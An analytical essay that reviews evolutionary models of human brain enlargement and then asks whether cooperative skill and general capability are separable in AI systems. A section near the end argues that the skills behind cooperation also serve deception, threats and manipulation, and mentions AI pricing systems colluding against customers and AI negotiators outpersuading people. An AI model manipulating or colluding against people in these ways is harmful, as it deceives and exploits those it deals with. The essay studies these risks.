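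Correlations also do not explain why an average woman's brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms rather than half or twice as much. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem to racing-car design. An engineer would use the laws of physics to work out the best combination of engine size, weight and shape. Plotting these features for many cars would reveal little about the problem. Similarly, researchers building a causal model of the brain specify what it requires from the body and what it is good for, then let a simulated population evolve and see how large its brains become. They can then change one condition and run the simulation again, which they cannot do with our ancestors.

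Models of brain growth can be checked against the fossil record of hominins, which are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that hominin brains grew mainly within species, not in jumps between species, and that growth was faster in more recent lineages. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that brain growth relative to body size accelerated. A good explanation therefore needs a cause that lasted a very long time and, if anything, became stronger.

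### When other humans became the main problem

An arms race among hominins could have driven this growth. The biologist Richard Alexander proposed the idea around 1990, and Flinn, Geary and Ward developed it in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races* (2005). They begin by arguing that group size, which the social brain hypothesis relies on, cannot explain why hominin brains grew so much more than those of other apes, because early hominins probably did not live in larger groups.

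Alexander argued that hominins became so good at coping with their surroundings that they were "their own principal hostile force of nature". He called this ecological dominance. Flinn, Geary and Ward define a species as ecologically dominant when selection on it comes less from climate, predators and hunger, and more from other members of the species. The kudzu vine is very successful but not ecologically dominant, because its traits are mainly adaptations to its surroundings rather than to other kudzu.

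Dominant hominins competed in coalitions. A hunting party soon stops gaining from extra members, but an alliance benefits from growing whenever its rivals do. Its members need social skill to hold it together while competing with each other. Each improvement in one coalition raises the level of skill the others need to compete. Other arms races run into outside limits. For example, a male guppy with a showier tail attracts more mates but also more predators. Flinn and colleagues think hominin intelligence largely escaped such limits because it also helped hominins get food and avoid danger.

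They expect this race to have produced both specialised and general abilities. Some features of social life, such as basic facial expressions, stay the same from one generation to the next and favour specialised mechanisms. A rival's next move is much less predictable. To prepare for it, a person has to imagine several possibilities and rehearse a response to each, which takes working memory and control of attention. People could then use these abilities for foraging too.

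Flinn and colleagues tested the account against fossils. Upright walking came at least two million years before the first substantial growth in brain size, and stone tools came more than half a million years before it, so neither seems to have caused it directly. Signs of ecological dominance appear at about the same time as this growth. *Homo erectus*, from about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller teeth and jaws than earlier hominins, ate more meat, and soon spread as far as Georgia and Java. Early members of the species had brains of 600–1,057 cubic centimetres, compared with 343–560 in *Australopithecus*. Later advances in hunting, such as spears and then bows, brought no matching increases in brain size.

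Flinn and colleagues saw no sign that brains grew most in the coldest or most changeable places, as they should have if harsh conditions had driven intelligence. They also note that major innovations appeared first in Africa, where most environments were relatively stable and rich. However, Will, Krapp and colleagues have since found that some features of the environment do predict brain size over the last million years (*Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, 2021). As Flinn and colleagues accept, the first growth in brain size also coincided with a better diet, which supports foraging explanations just as well.

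A more serious difficulty is that the fossils show that hominins were successful, but not that they were dominant. Hominins who reached Java could evidently cope with many habitats, but so can plants such as kudzu. For the theory to hold, rivals must have mattered more than food and predators, and it is hard to see how bones and tools could establish this. Flinn and colleagues consider it a strength that their account fails if any one of its parts fails. That is a strength only if researchers can test the parts, and Flinn and colleagues admit that the data for a direct test often do not exist.

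### Two simulated arms races

A verbal argument cannot show whether such a race would start or how long it would take. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates one in populations of 50 to 150. In the model, males invent social strategies, learn them from others and use them in contests with other males. Males who win more contests mate more.

Genes control two traits. Learning ability determines how easily a male picks up strategies, and cerebral capacity determines how many he can hold. Both lower his chance of surviving to adulthood. The strategies that win more contests also tend to be more complex. A male learns a strategy at a rate proportional to

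(his learning ability) / (the strategy's complexity)

and the rate falls as his brain fills up.

In the model, everyone starts with zero learning ability and zero capacity, and almost nothing changes for thousands of generations because neither trait is useful without the other. A male with capacity but no learning ability cannot learn the strategies he has room for, and he is less likely to survive. Eventually both kinds of mutation last long enough in the population for some males to learn something useful. Learning ability, capacity and the number of strategies then rise rapidly until the disadvantages of a large brain stop them. This rise typically begins after 5,000–25,000 generations, and the brain becomes substantial within another 5,000–10,000, or about 115,000–230,000 years at 23 years per generation.

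The outcome depends on how much a winner gains. In one set of runs, capacity, which could not exceed 64, reached an average of 57 when a male who won every contest could fertilise 20 females, and 47.5 when he could fertilise only five. The strategies became simpler over time, because males learn a strategy twice as fast if it is half as complex, so simple strategies spread before complex ones can. The brains that evolve therefore hold many simple strategies, which is rather different from Humphrey's comparison of social life to chess.

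Brains grow in this model because Gavrilets and Vose assume that every extra strategy helps to win contests and that winners have more offspring. They also set the maximum capacity in advance, so the model cannot predict how large a brain should become. They offer the model as a test of whether the idea is plausible, and say it does not explain why only the human lineage took this path. The model is as much about culture as rivalry, since it makes a large brain useless unless males learn from each other.

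In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated a race over cooperation instead. Each of their 50 individuals is a small artificial neural network, a set of linked units that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are the payoffs the individual and its partner received in the last round, and the output is the probability that the individual will cooperate in the next. A network can evolve up to ten units for calculation and ten for memory, but the simulation reduces the fitness of larger networks. An individual with none of these units either always cooperates or always defects.

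The networks played one of two games, with these payoffs to the player in each round:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the partner does, so cooperation should disappear. In the snowdrift game, it is better to cooperate with a defector than to defect as well, so some cooperation survives. If *k* of the 50 individuals cooperate, cooperators and defectors do equally well when

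5(*k* − 1) + 2(50 − *k*) = 8*k* + (49 − *k*)

This gives *k* = 11.5, or 23% of the population.

When the same partners meet repeatedly, each can benefit from responding to what the other did. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations, and selection for larger networks was strongest as cooperation rose above the level expected from single rounds. When nearly everyone defects, a network needs no memory to do the same. When nearly everyone cooperates, a network that always cooperates does about as well as one that discriminates, and it avoids the penalty for size. But networks that always cooperate are easy to exploit, so defectors return and the cycle repeats. A larger network is most useful between these extremes, when it can cooperate with cooperators and defect against everyone else.

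Responsive strategies also favoured further intelligence, as the Machiavellian hypothesis predicts. They did so throughout in the snowdrift game, but only once cooperation was common in the prisoner's dilemma. Populations with larger networks cooperated somewhat less on average in the prisoner's dilemma (a correlation of −0.23), while network size and cooperation were practically uncorrelated in the snowdrift game.

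These results show that the problems of cooperation can favour a larger brain, but not that they were more important than finding food, because the game is the networks' only task. If the networks had to predict when fruit ripens, selection would presumably favour larger ones too.

### A brain that has to pay for itself

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) puts social and ecological problems into the same model. The model simulates females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Energy that a female uses to grow one kind of tissue is not available to grow the others. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy for growth and reproduction. Natural selection then adjusts how much energy females use to grow each tissue at each age.

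The model's values for the energy needed to maintain tissue come mostly from measurements. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), which uses a later version of the model, lists 313 megajoules a year to maintain a kilogram of brain and 30 for a kilogram of ordinary tissue. At those rates, a woman with 1.3 kilograms of brain and 49 of ordinary tissue would need about 407 megajoules a year for her brain and 1,470 for the rest. Her brain would use about 22% of the total, close to its share in real adults.

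A female gets her energy by meeting four kinds of challenge, and the researchers varied the proportions:

| Challenge | Example | Usual effect of replacing ecological challenges with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | – |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner of the same age | Smaller brain |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting another female | Larger or smaller brain, depending on how skill pays off; smaller body |
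| Competition between groups | Two females outwitting two others | Smaller brain, but an even greater reduction in body size |

The mix that best matched modern women was about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with a real average of 1.31.

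These percentages describe how often a female in the model faces each kind of challenge, not how much each contributed to her brain size. The Scientist's *What made human brains so big* misreads them when it credits environmental challenges with about 60% of the increase in brain size. In the model, ecological challenges enlarge the brain, and the 40% that are social make it smaller than it would otherwise be. The best match for Neanderthals, who had larger brains, was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

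Cooperation shrinks the brain because a female can rely on her partner's skills. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of getting a meal is *s* / (*s* + 10), where *s* is the total skill applied to the task. A lone female who raises her skill from 10 to 11 improves her chance from 50% to 52.4%. If a partner also brings 10 units, the same improvement raises their chance only from 66.7% to 67.7%. With a partner, the extra brain tissue uses the same energy but brings in less than half as much additional food, so selection favours females who grow a smaller brain and put the energy into reproduction. Their partners evolve in the same way.

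Competition fails for a different reason. If two rivals both become cleverer, neither wins more often, but both have a larger brain to feed. In some simulations brain size went up and down in cycles, and in others it collapsed as females bred early instead of growing. Practical problems are effective in this model because they do not get harder as animals get cleverer. A nut does not evolve a better defence when a female learns to crack it, so her skill keeps bringing in the energy her brain needs. Humphrey thought practical problems could not drive intelligence very far for this same reason.

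In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains also evolved only if additional skill still brought a large benefit to a female who was already highly skilled. They suggest that culture made this possible, because a skilled person can go on learning from what others know. The model does not include culture, so this is a conjecture, though the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues show how accumulated knowledge could favour larger brains. If the conjecture is right, the result counts against the Machiavellian version of the social intelligence hypothesis but fits the cultural version quite well.

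### What does social success bring?

David Geary, who helped develop Alexander's account, doubted that the model captured how hard it is to live in groups. According to The Scientist, he told New Scientist that the model's conclusion was "surprising and likely premature".

I think the most important limitation of González-Forero and Gardner's model is that females gain only energy from social success. The model has no males, and the chance of survival is the same whatever a female does, so good allies cannot protect her infants or help her live longer. In Gavrilets and Vose's model, winners get mates, and the population stays about the same size however much its members put into competing. An arms race that would starve the females in González-Forero and Gardner's model can therefore continue in Gavrilets and Vose's. Real hominins presumably competed for both food and mates, so we can't tell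 from either result what happened.

Cooperation is also very simple in the model. A female cannot choose her partner, remember who contributed little last time or refuse to share, although these decisions made larger networks worthwhile in McNally and colleagues' games. If partners could avoid a female who contributed little, she would gain less by relying on their brains, and cooperation might no longer make brains smaller.

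Evidence from other animals is mixed. Naked mole rats are the most cooperative breeders among the mole rats and have the smallest relative brain size. Yet mammals whose mothers get help raising their young tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner reply that help for the young is different from cooperation between adults of the same age. This distinction is reasonable, but it means their result applies to only one kind of cooperation.

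The close match to human brain size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the mix of challenges to fit adult brain and body size. They could adjust three proportions in the mix (the fourth is whatever remains) and also tried different assumptions about how skill affects success, which gave them a lot of freedom to match two numbers. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say the later version of the model has 26 parameters, although the groups they list add up to 28. Twelve come from measurements, but they adjusted five by hand until the simulated females grew roughly as real ones do, and partly adjusted two more in this way. The model's realistic childhood is therefore not fully independent evidence either.

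McElreath nevertheless considers the method a major advance on regression, because anyone who doubts the result can change an assumption and see how the result changes. He would like more data on how fast people's skills improve with age, since the predictions are sensitive to such details.

### A by-product of fertility?

González-Forero's 2024 version of the model follows the population as it evolves, whereas the earlier one calculated only the end point. Adult brain size evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. He concludes that selection directly favours only more ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and never a larger brain. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with the number of follicles.

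In simplified form, his equation for the change in brain size is

change = *m* × (*C*₁*s*₁ + *C*₂*s*₂ + …)

Here *m* is the supply of mutations, *s*₁ is how strongly selection favours more follicles at the first age, and *C*₁ is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicles at that age. Each later age has its own *s* and *C*. If all the covariances are zero, brain size does not evolve, however useful a larger brain might be.

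The covariances come from the way a female develops. A mutation that puts more energy into her brain leaves less for reproduction early in life. Later, her skills bring in more energy and she can produce more follicles. When ecological challenges are difficult and skills continue to yield benefits, the later gain is large enough for such mutations to spread. Ecology, and perhaps culture, therefore enlarge the brain by changing how brain growth affects later fertility.

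González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain in this model a spandrel, Gould and Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else. An earlier study found that selection acted directly on brain size, but it assumed that selection on other traits did not matter.

The word "by-product" is misleading because it suggests that the brain was not what made these females successful. Larger brains brought in energy, and females with more energy had more offspring. By the same reasoning, a cat's sharp claws would be a by-product if they helped it only by bringing in food. The model has no direct selection on the brain because it assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends directly only on follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that this is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". When they also count indirect effects, selection mostly favours larger brains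 early in the simulation and slightly smaller ones near the end.

They also cite real genetic links between brains and fertility, such as a large overlap between genes active in the brain and those active in the testis. These links only weakly support the model, because in the model separate genes control the growth of each tissue and the correlation arises from how females use energy.

The evolution of brain size also depends on ancestry. Under the conditions that produce a human-sized brain, a population whose ancestors had small bodies can lose its brain altogether. Two lineages facing the same challenges could therefore evolve in opposite directions, which may help explain why other primates did not evolve human-sized brains.

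In 2025, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils of six *Homo* species. The model reproduces the species' final brain and body sizes well, and larger-brained species take longer to grow their brains, as expected. In the model, brain growth ends at two to three years of age in *Homo habilis* and after 12 in modern humans. Recent scans also show modern human brain volume peaking at about 12.

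The simulated pace of evolution fits the fossil record less well. Simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size within about 1.1 million years of a *habilis*-like start, much earlier than the fossils indicate. The brain of simulated *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles. One likely reason is that the researchers switch abruptly between sets of conditions. Gradual changes might produce the slower growth seen in fossils, but the model does not explain why the conditions changed. It also implies that early hominins got their food mainly by cooperating and later ones mainly alone. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this seems hard to reconcile with living chimpanzees, which cooperate over food much more in some places than in others.

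A simulation that once took three or four days now takes three or four minutes, so researchers can compare many versions of the model against the same fossils. The most informative alternative would be a version in which social success also brings mates, protection or a longer life.

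## Does a social origin make cooperative skill inseparable from general ability in AI?

Even if social life made humans intelligent, it would not follow that cooperative skill and general ability are inseparable in AI. AI systems did not evolve in primate groups, and developers train today's language models largely on human writing. A complete explanation of why human brains grew would therefore still leave open how an AI system's abilities depend on one another. AI researchers have drawn on the social intelligence hypothesis for years, but their conclusions are usually weaker than a claim of inseparability, or about something else.

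### What AI researchers have concluded

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, called for a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. They write that this requires "distinct kinds of social intelligence and skills", which they sort into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. They also credit humans with an "increasingly general cooperative intelligence", meaning an ability to solve many kinds of cooperation problem, from personal disputes to arms control. This ability could be general across cooperation problems without helping with other tasks, such as geometry.

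Dafoe and colleagues worried that AI was becoming capable without becoming cooperative. Many of its famous successes were in chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so there is nothing to cooperate about. Around 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to research on multiple agents were to work on such games, compared with 2% of economics papers' citations. *Cooperative AI*, a 2021 comment in *Nature*, likewise described self-driving vehicles as increasingly good at handling the natural world but still novices at coordinating with other road users. These narrow systems are poor evidence about general ones. But if cooperative skill came automatically with capability, there would be little need for a separate field to develop it.

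*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes more use of the evolutionary hypothesis, citing both Byrne and Dunbar. It starts from the problem that an AI agent learning by trial and error in a small, unchanging world settles into a routine, and then generates no new experience to learn from. Other agents can prevent this by changing the task it faces. An agent learning chess can play copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own standard. If it played only grandmasters, it would never win, and so would never find out which moves were good.

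Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues hope that competition, relationships and culture together could produce "compounding innovation", in which each new behaviour creates openings for the next, but they say only that this approach "suggests a path". They acknowledge that arms races alone tend to stall, and that the multi-agent systems of the time had not achieved compounding innovation. They also think engineers could simply build some of the ingredients, such as a social learning module, but engineers could presumably also leave that module out.

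Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, traces the human "intelligence explosion" to the time when people formed societies and began to cooperate (*Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, Harvard Gazette, 2025). *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) states as fact that primate intelligence "scaled with social group size, not habitat difficulty", citing Dunbar's 1998 paper. Comparisons of primate brains published since Dunbar's paper do not justify stating this as fact.

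Their conclusion, however, is about groups. They expect more powerful AI to come from "composing richer social systems" of people and machines. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. This may be true, but it would mean that a group can be intelligent even if its members are not. The example does not show that any one member's cooperative skill rises with its general capability.

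In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) argue that if the hypothesis is broadly right, reasoning and problem solving are "by-products of our social intelligence". They infer that a machine would need a long period of learning within a human culture to pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person. But the Turing test is itself a social test, so it is unsurprising that passing it would take social learning. Edmonds and Gershenson also deny that general intelligence exists, because any way of learning that suits some problems will suit others badly. This means they cannot hold that cooperative skill is inseparable from general intelligence.

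### From human evolution to AI

The strong conclusion needs a longer argument than any of these, with four premises:

1. The selection that made human ancestors intelligent was mainly social.
2. It produced a general ability.
3. People still use that general ability to deal with one another.
4. AI systems acquire and organise their abilities in a relevantly similar way.

Therefore, cooperative skill and general capability cannot be separated in AI.

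The premise that social life drove the evolution of larger brains is doubtful, because group size predicts primate brain size poorly and, in one detailed model, human-sized brains evolve mainly in response to ecological challenges. The premise that primate intelligence is general has better support, because species that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. The link between that general ability and group life is much weaker.

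A general ability may still produce separate skills. Burkart and colleagues describe the mind as a mix of modules that develop on their own and modules that an animal builds by learning something until it becomes automatic. Reading is an example of the second kind. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it, yet Agüera y Arcas and Manyika note in *AI Is Evolving* that literate people have an area of the cortex that specialises in recognising words. They infer that the cortex applies one general learning method to many different tasks. General ability lets people learn to read, but they still need lessons, and many intelligent people have never learned. Cooperative skill could also be something that any capable system can learn but that a system lacks if it has never practised it.

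People surely use some general abilities, such as memory, to deal with each other. But a lot of cooperation needs little thought. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that mammals rely on bonding hormones to form attachments, which makes relationships easier to manage. Social mammals that live in groups of closer relatives share more of the care of their young, but they form fewer coalitions and have smaller brains. Some ants and other social insects have worker castes with reduced brains. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that very close cooperation favours simple members because clever ones are harder for the group to control.

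These animals show that cooperation can increase while individual intelligence falls. They do not quite show the same for cooperative *skill*, because an ant cooperates with its nestmates in a fixed way and could not negotiate with a stranger. The more flexible the cooperation, the more plausibly it draws on general intelligence.

The premise about AI is the one that the evolutionary evidence cannot support at all. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika themselves stress that language models work very differently from brains, but they think this doesn't affect whether a model is intelligent, just as an aeroplane's wing is a wing although it is not built like a bird's. The comparison is reasonable, but it also shows why the argument for inseparability fails. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, so a bird with damaged wings loses both. An aeroplane gets lift from its wings and thrust from its engines,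 and a glider has lift without an engine. Functions that share an organ in an animal may depend on separate parts in a machine.

Some signs suggest that AI agents do not form societies as people do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted hundreds of thousands of them in early 2026. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports an analysis by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found that most agents never returned to their own threads and reciprocated far less than people do on any human platform. However, the agents had no outside task that required them to work together, so they may have been able to cooperate but had no reason to.

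Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that the two abilities cannot be separated. They concern only how the abilities arose and how people and machines happen to use them. To show that the abilities are inseparable, someone would have to try to change one without the other and fail.

### Three meanings of "inseparable"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from an ambiguity. Somebody who calls cooperative skill and general ability inseparable may mean that a system needs social training to become generally capable, that both abilities run on the same machinery, or that work on one in practice advances the other. These claims need different premises:

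| Claim | What it requires | Does it need a social origin of human intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| General ability needs social training | AI systems that learn without others remain limited | No, but such an origin would make it more plausible |
| Both use the same machinery | Changing one ability in a system changes the other | No |
| Work on one advances the other | Methods, data or tools carry over | No |

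The claim about social training is closest to the conclusions researchers have drawn from evolution and child development. In *Social Neuro AI*, Bolotta and Dumas (2022) call social interaction the "dark matter" of AI and an essential element of advanced cognition. They point out that many animals learn from one another, such as bees that prefer the flowers other bees visit and chimpanzees that master a technique only when their group includes a trained expert. The University of Waterloo's summary of the *Nature* comment, *AI Institute Member, Kate Larson* (2021), adds that an infant's brain does not develop fully without social interaction.

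These examples show that social learning helps animals that live short lives and have few chances to experiment. An AI system can practise millions of times, so it may need a teacher less. Even if it did need social training, that would not make cooperative skill and general ability inseparable afterwards. Developers might train a system among other agents and later remove much of its social skill without losing the rest, as builders remove scaffolding once an arch is finished.

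Evolutionary history is nearly irrelevant to the claim about shared machinery, which is that the finished system uses the same parts for negotiating and for solving equations. That could be true even if human brains grew entirely because of a fruit diet, and false even if every human ability had a social origin.

The practical claim is the easiest to defend. Dafoe and colleagues describe a technique developed for poker, a game of pure conflict, that other researchers later used to improve performance in games where players' interests partly coincide. Training among many agents can also improve general ability if it teaches a system to plan. But these benefits vary by project. A method for predicting a partner's next move may help with many tasks, while a standard format for contracts between agents will probably do little to improve a system's mathematics.

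Tests can also make cooperative skill and general ability look more closely linked than they are. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines social intelligence as how well an agent performs in environments that contain other agents. Under this definition, its relation to general intelligence depends on which environments and agents the tester chooses. For example, a robot football player with poor vision will do badly at teamwork however well it understands its teammates.

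Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo consider treating general intelligence as a special case of social intelligence in which the other agents hardly matter. This definition may be useful, but it would make general and social intelligence inseparable only because of how the terms are defined.

### The best case for a link

A better argument for inseparability is that cooperative tasks also require general abilities. Dafoe and colleagues imagine a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone. The car has to judge whether the pedestrian has noticed it, predict where both of them will be in a few seconds, and choose among several actions. Only the first of these is specifically social. The car would need the same ability to predict and plan if a ball were rolling into the road. Any agent that cooperates over a long project also needs to remember what it promised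 and work out how to deliver it, so a system that is bad at planning and memory will be a bad partner, whatever its other abilities.

Language models add a further reason, because they learn from the record of a social species. Evans and colleagues describe what enters the machine as "social intelligence in externalized form". A model predicts the next line of a murder story better if it tracks which characters know about the murder. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika report that language models do about as well as people on tests of mentalising. They find this unsurprising because the stories, dialogues and comment threads in the training text are full of people thinking about other people.

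If a social origin does make cooperative skill inseparable from general ability, a developer could not easily train a language model on human knowledge without also teaching it how people deal with each other. Scientists answer objections in their papers, and textbook writers anticipate what students will misunderstand. Removing everything that reveals how people deal with each other would remove most of the text.

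*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence. The study gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering, and to DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but lacks that training. The researchers used another AI model to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning. After they allowed for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers, and about 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight on to a wrong answer.

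Kim and colleagues also amplified an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, and the model became more accurate. In another experiment, they trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct answers in the right format, yet the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective. Models that had first learned to reason in dialogue improved faster than those that had first learned to reason in monologue, particularly early in training.

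This is evidence that habits useful in conversation also help with reasoning. Its bearing on cooperation is less clear. When a model argues with itself, all the voices share one goal, and none can keep a secret, break a promise or walk away. Words such as "wait" and "but" may also just be how people mark corrections in writing, even when they aren't addressing anyone. The researchers changed a conversational feature and measured accuracy, but they did not measure whether the model became a better cooperative partner, which would be needed to show that cooperative skill is inseparable from general ability.

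The puzzle experiment also weakens the claim that general ability needs social training, at least for models that have already learned from human text. Its models got better at arithmetic with no other agent present. Human text is a product of social life, but learning from text about negotiation is different from negotiating.

Two abilities can share components without improving together. Dafoe and colleagues give a case in which better reasoning makes cooperation worse. Two players play a prisoner's dilemma ten times, and each earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Both know the tenth round is the last, so neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If both players reason back to the first round, and know that the other will too, they always defect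 and earn nothing. Players who cannot see so far ahead might cooperate for most of the game and finish with nearly 10 points each.

A highly skilled cooperator would look for a way out, such as a binding agreement. Finding one takes intelligence, but also knowledge of agreements and a partner who can make them. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, make a similar point about everyday objects equipped with AI. They imagine a group of these objects trying to help a bullied, depressed teenager, and describe how the objects might raise false alarms, reach a deadlock, or be misled by a corrupted member. The scenario is not an experiment, but it shows how capable agents could fail together.

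Finally, large models may use different parts for different tasks. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika note that even models built as a single unit develop specialised parts as they grow. If bargaining and algebra come to depend on different parts, a developer might be able to change one ability with little effect on the other. The case for a link therefore suggests that flexible cooperation probably requires some general ability, but even a great deal of it doesn't guarantee that a system will cooperate well.

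### What cooperation shares with manipulation

Under the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, helping companions and tricking them draw on the same social skills. If AI systems are at all similar, cooperative skill may be harder to separate from skill at deception than from skill at mathematics. This comparison is more worrying than the usual one in debates about inseparability, which is between cooperative skill and general capability.

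This doesn't depend on how human intelligence evolved. It follows from what the tasks require, as one can see by taking the four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation and asking how else an agent could use them:

| Capability | Use in cooperation | Use against others |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Finding out what a partner wants | Finding a target's weaknesses |
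| Communication | Being believed when honest, and spotting lies | Being believed when lying |
| Commitment | Making credible promises | Making credible threats |
| Institutions | Designing rules that benefit everyone | Designing rules that secure obedience or serve a few |

A negotiator and a swindler both need to know what the other side believes, while someone proving a theorem usually doesn't. If a developer could remove a system's ability to work out what others believe, it would become worse at both negotiating and swindling, but it might remain almost as good at algebra. Listing the capabilities each task needs doesn't establish this, and real systems may turn out differently. Still, this shared need is a better reason to expect a link between cooperation and deception than evolutionary history is to expect one between cooperation and mathematics.

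Commitment shows how close the two uses can be. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and each earns 0. If one player can make a binding promise to cooperate exactly when the other does, both cooperate and each earns 1, so the ability to commit benefits both players.

Now suppose that the same agent plays Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, each earns 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver earns 0.5 and the other 1.5. With no way to commit, one stable outcome is that each swerves half the time, which earns each an average of

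(1 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.75

If one driver can make a binding commitment to go straight, the other's best reply is to swerve. This avoids a crash and raises their combined payoff from 1.5 to 2, but the committed driver gets 1.5 of that, and the other's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The first driver has used the same skill that solved the prisoner's dilemma to gain at the second's expense.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define cooperative social intelligence as the capability to perform best where other agents share the same rewards, and competitive social intelligence as the capability to perform best where others compete for them. The two definitions differ in how the rewards are arranged and don't specify different mental skills.

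Some training methods have the same ambiguity. Bolotta and Dumas cite research in which agents coordinated and communicated better after researchers rewarded them for influencing other agents' actions. Influence helped the group in those experiments, but an agent can also influence others by misleading them, and a reward based only on influence does not distinguish helping from misleading.

The overlap is unlikely to be complete. A liar has to keep a false story consistent, which an honest partner does not, and a fair partner has to judge what counts as a reasonable share. How an agent uses its skills also depends greatly on what it wants. Dafoe and colleagues treat agents' preferences as largely outside their field, which takes them as given and studies how agents can do well together. Progress in cooperative skill does not solve the separate problem of getting an AI system to want what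 its users intend.

### Advancing cooperation selectively

Some researchers hope to make AI systems more cooperative without making them more dangerous. If cooperative skill were inseparable from general capability, any improvement in it would also make the systems more capable in general. The arguments that the two are inseparable are weak, so it remains possible to improve cooperative skill selectively. But such work can still make a system better at manipulation, even if it leaves the system's mathematical ability unchanged.

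Dafoe and colleagues suggest that competition between groups may be a valuable way to teach cooperation, but warn that it may then be hard to train cooperative skill without also training "skill in coercion and competition". A team that learns to cooperate in order to beat other teams also learns to compete with them. Cooperation can also do harm without deceit. Companies that use AI to set prices may end up colluding against their customers, perhaps even if their systems never explicitly communicate.

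They reply that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill will probably do more good than harm. They argue that when everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train will win about as often as before, while gains in cooperation add up. They also note that larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, have tended to do better than smaller, more parasitic ones.

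The point about cancelling holds for agents that improve together, but if an AI system becomes much better at persuasion and the person talking to it does not, nothing cancels. Dafoe and colleagues limit their hypothesis to broadly distributed gains, so it does not cover this case. The case may be common, since a company can upgrade its negotiating system overnight, much faster than its customers can learn to negotiate better.

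They also make a more promising suggestion, to look for capabilities that help with cooperation more than with coercion. One candidate is the ability to make contracts, which take effect only if everyone involved accepts them. In the game of Chicken, the two drivers could agree that both will swerve, and each would earn 1. Neither would accept a deal worth less than the 0.75 they expect without one. But if one driver can still commit alone to going straight, the other expects only 0.5 without a deal and may accept a worse one. Contracts therefore favour cooperation only where something also limits threats.

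Dafoe and colleagues also suggest trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. These all make honest messages easier to believe without making lies more convincing. They also all change an agent's surroundings rather than the agent itself. Evans and colleagues favour a similar approach, which they call institutional alignment. A courtroom, for example, works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them.

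It may therefore be easier to advance cooperation selectively by improving the rules and records that agents rely on than by improving their social skills, although an agent that understands a reputation system well may also see how to cheat it. Researchers who train a social skill such as negotiation should check whether the system has also become better at misleading the other side, which is the most likely side effect, and whether it has become more capable in general.

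## Do social and general abilities come apart in existing AI systems?

Researchers can test directly whether cooperative skill and general ability are separable in AI. The best evidence that they are would be a system that is good at mathematics, science or planning but bad at reaching joint benefits with others, a system with the opposite profile, or training that improves one ability without changing the other.

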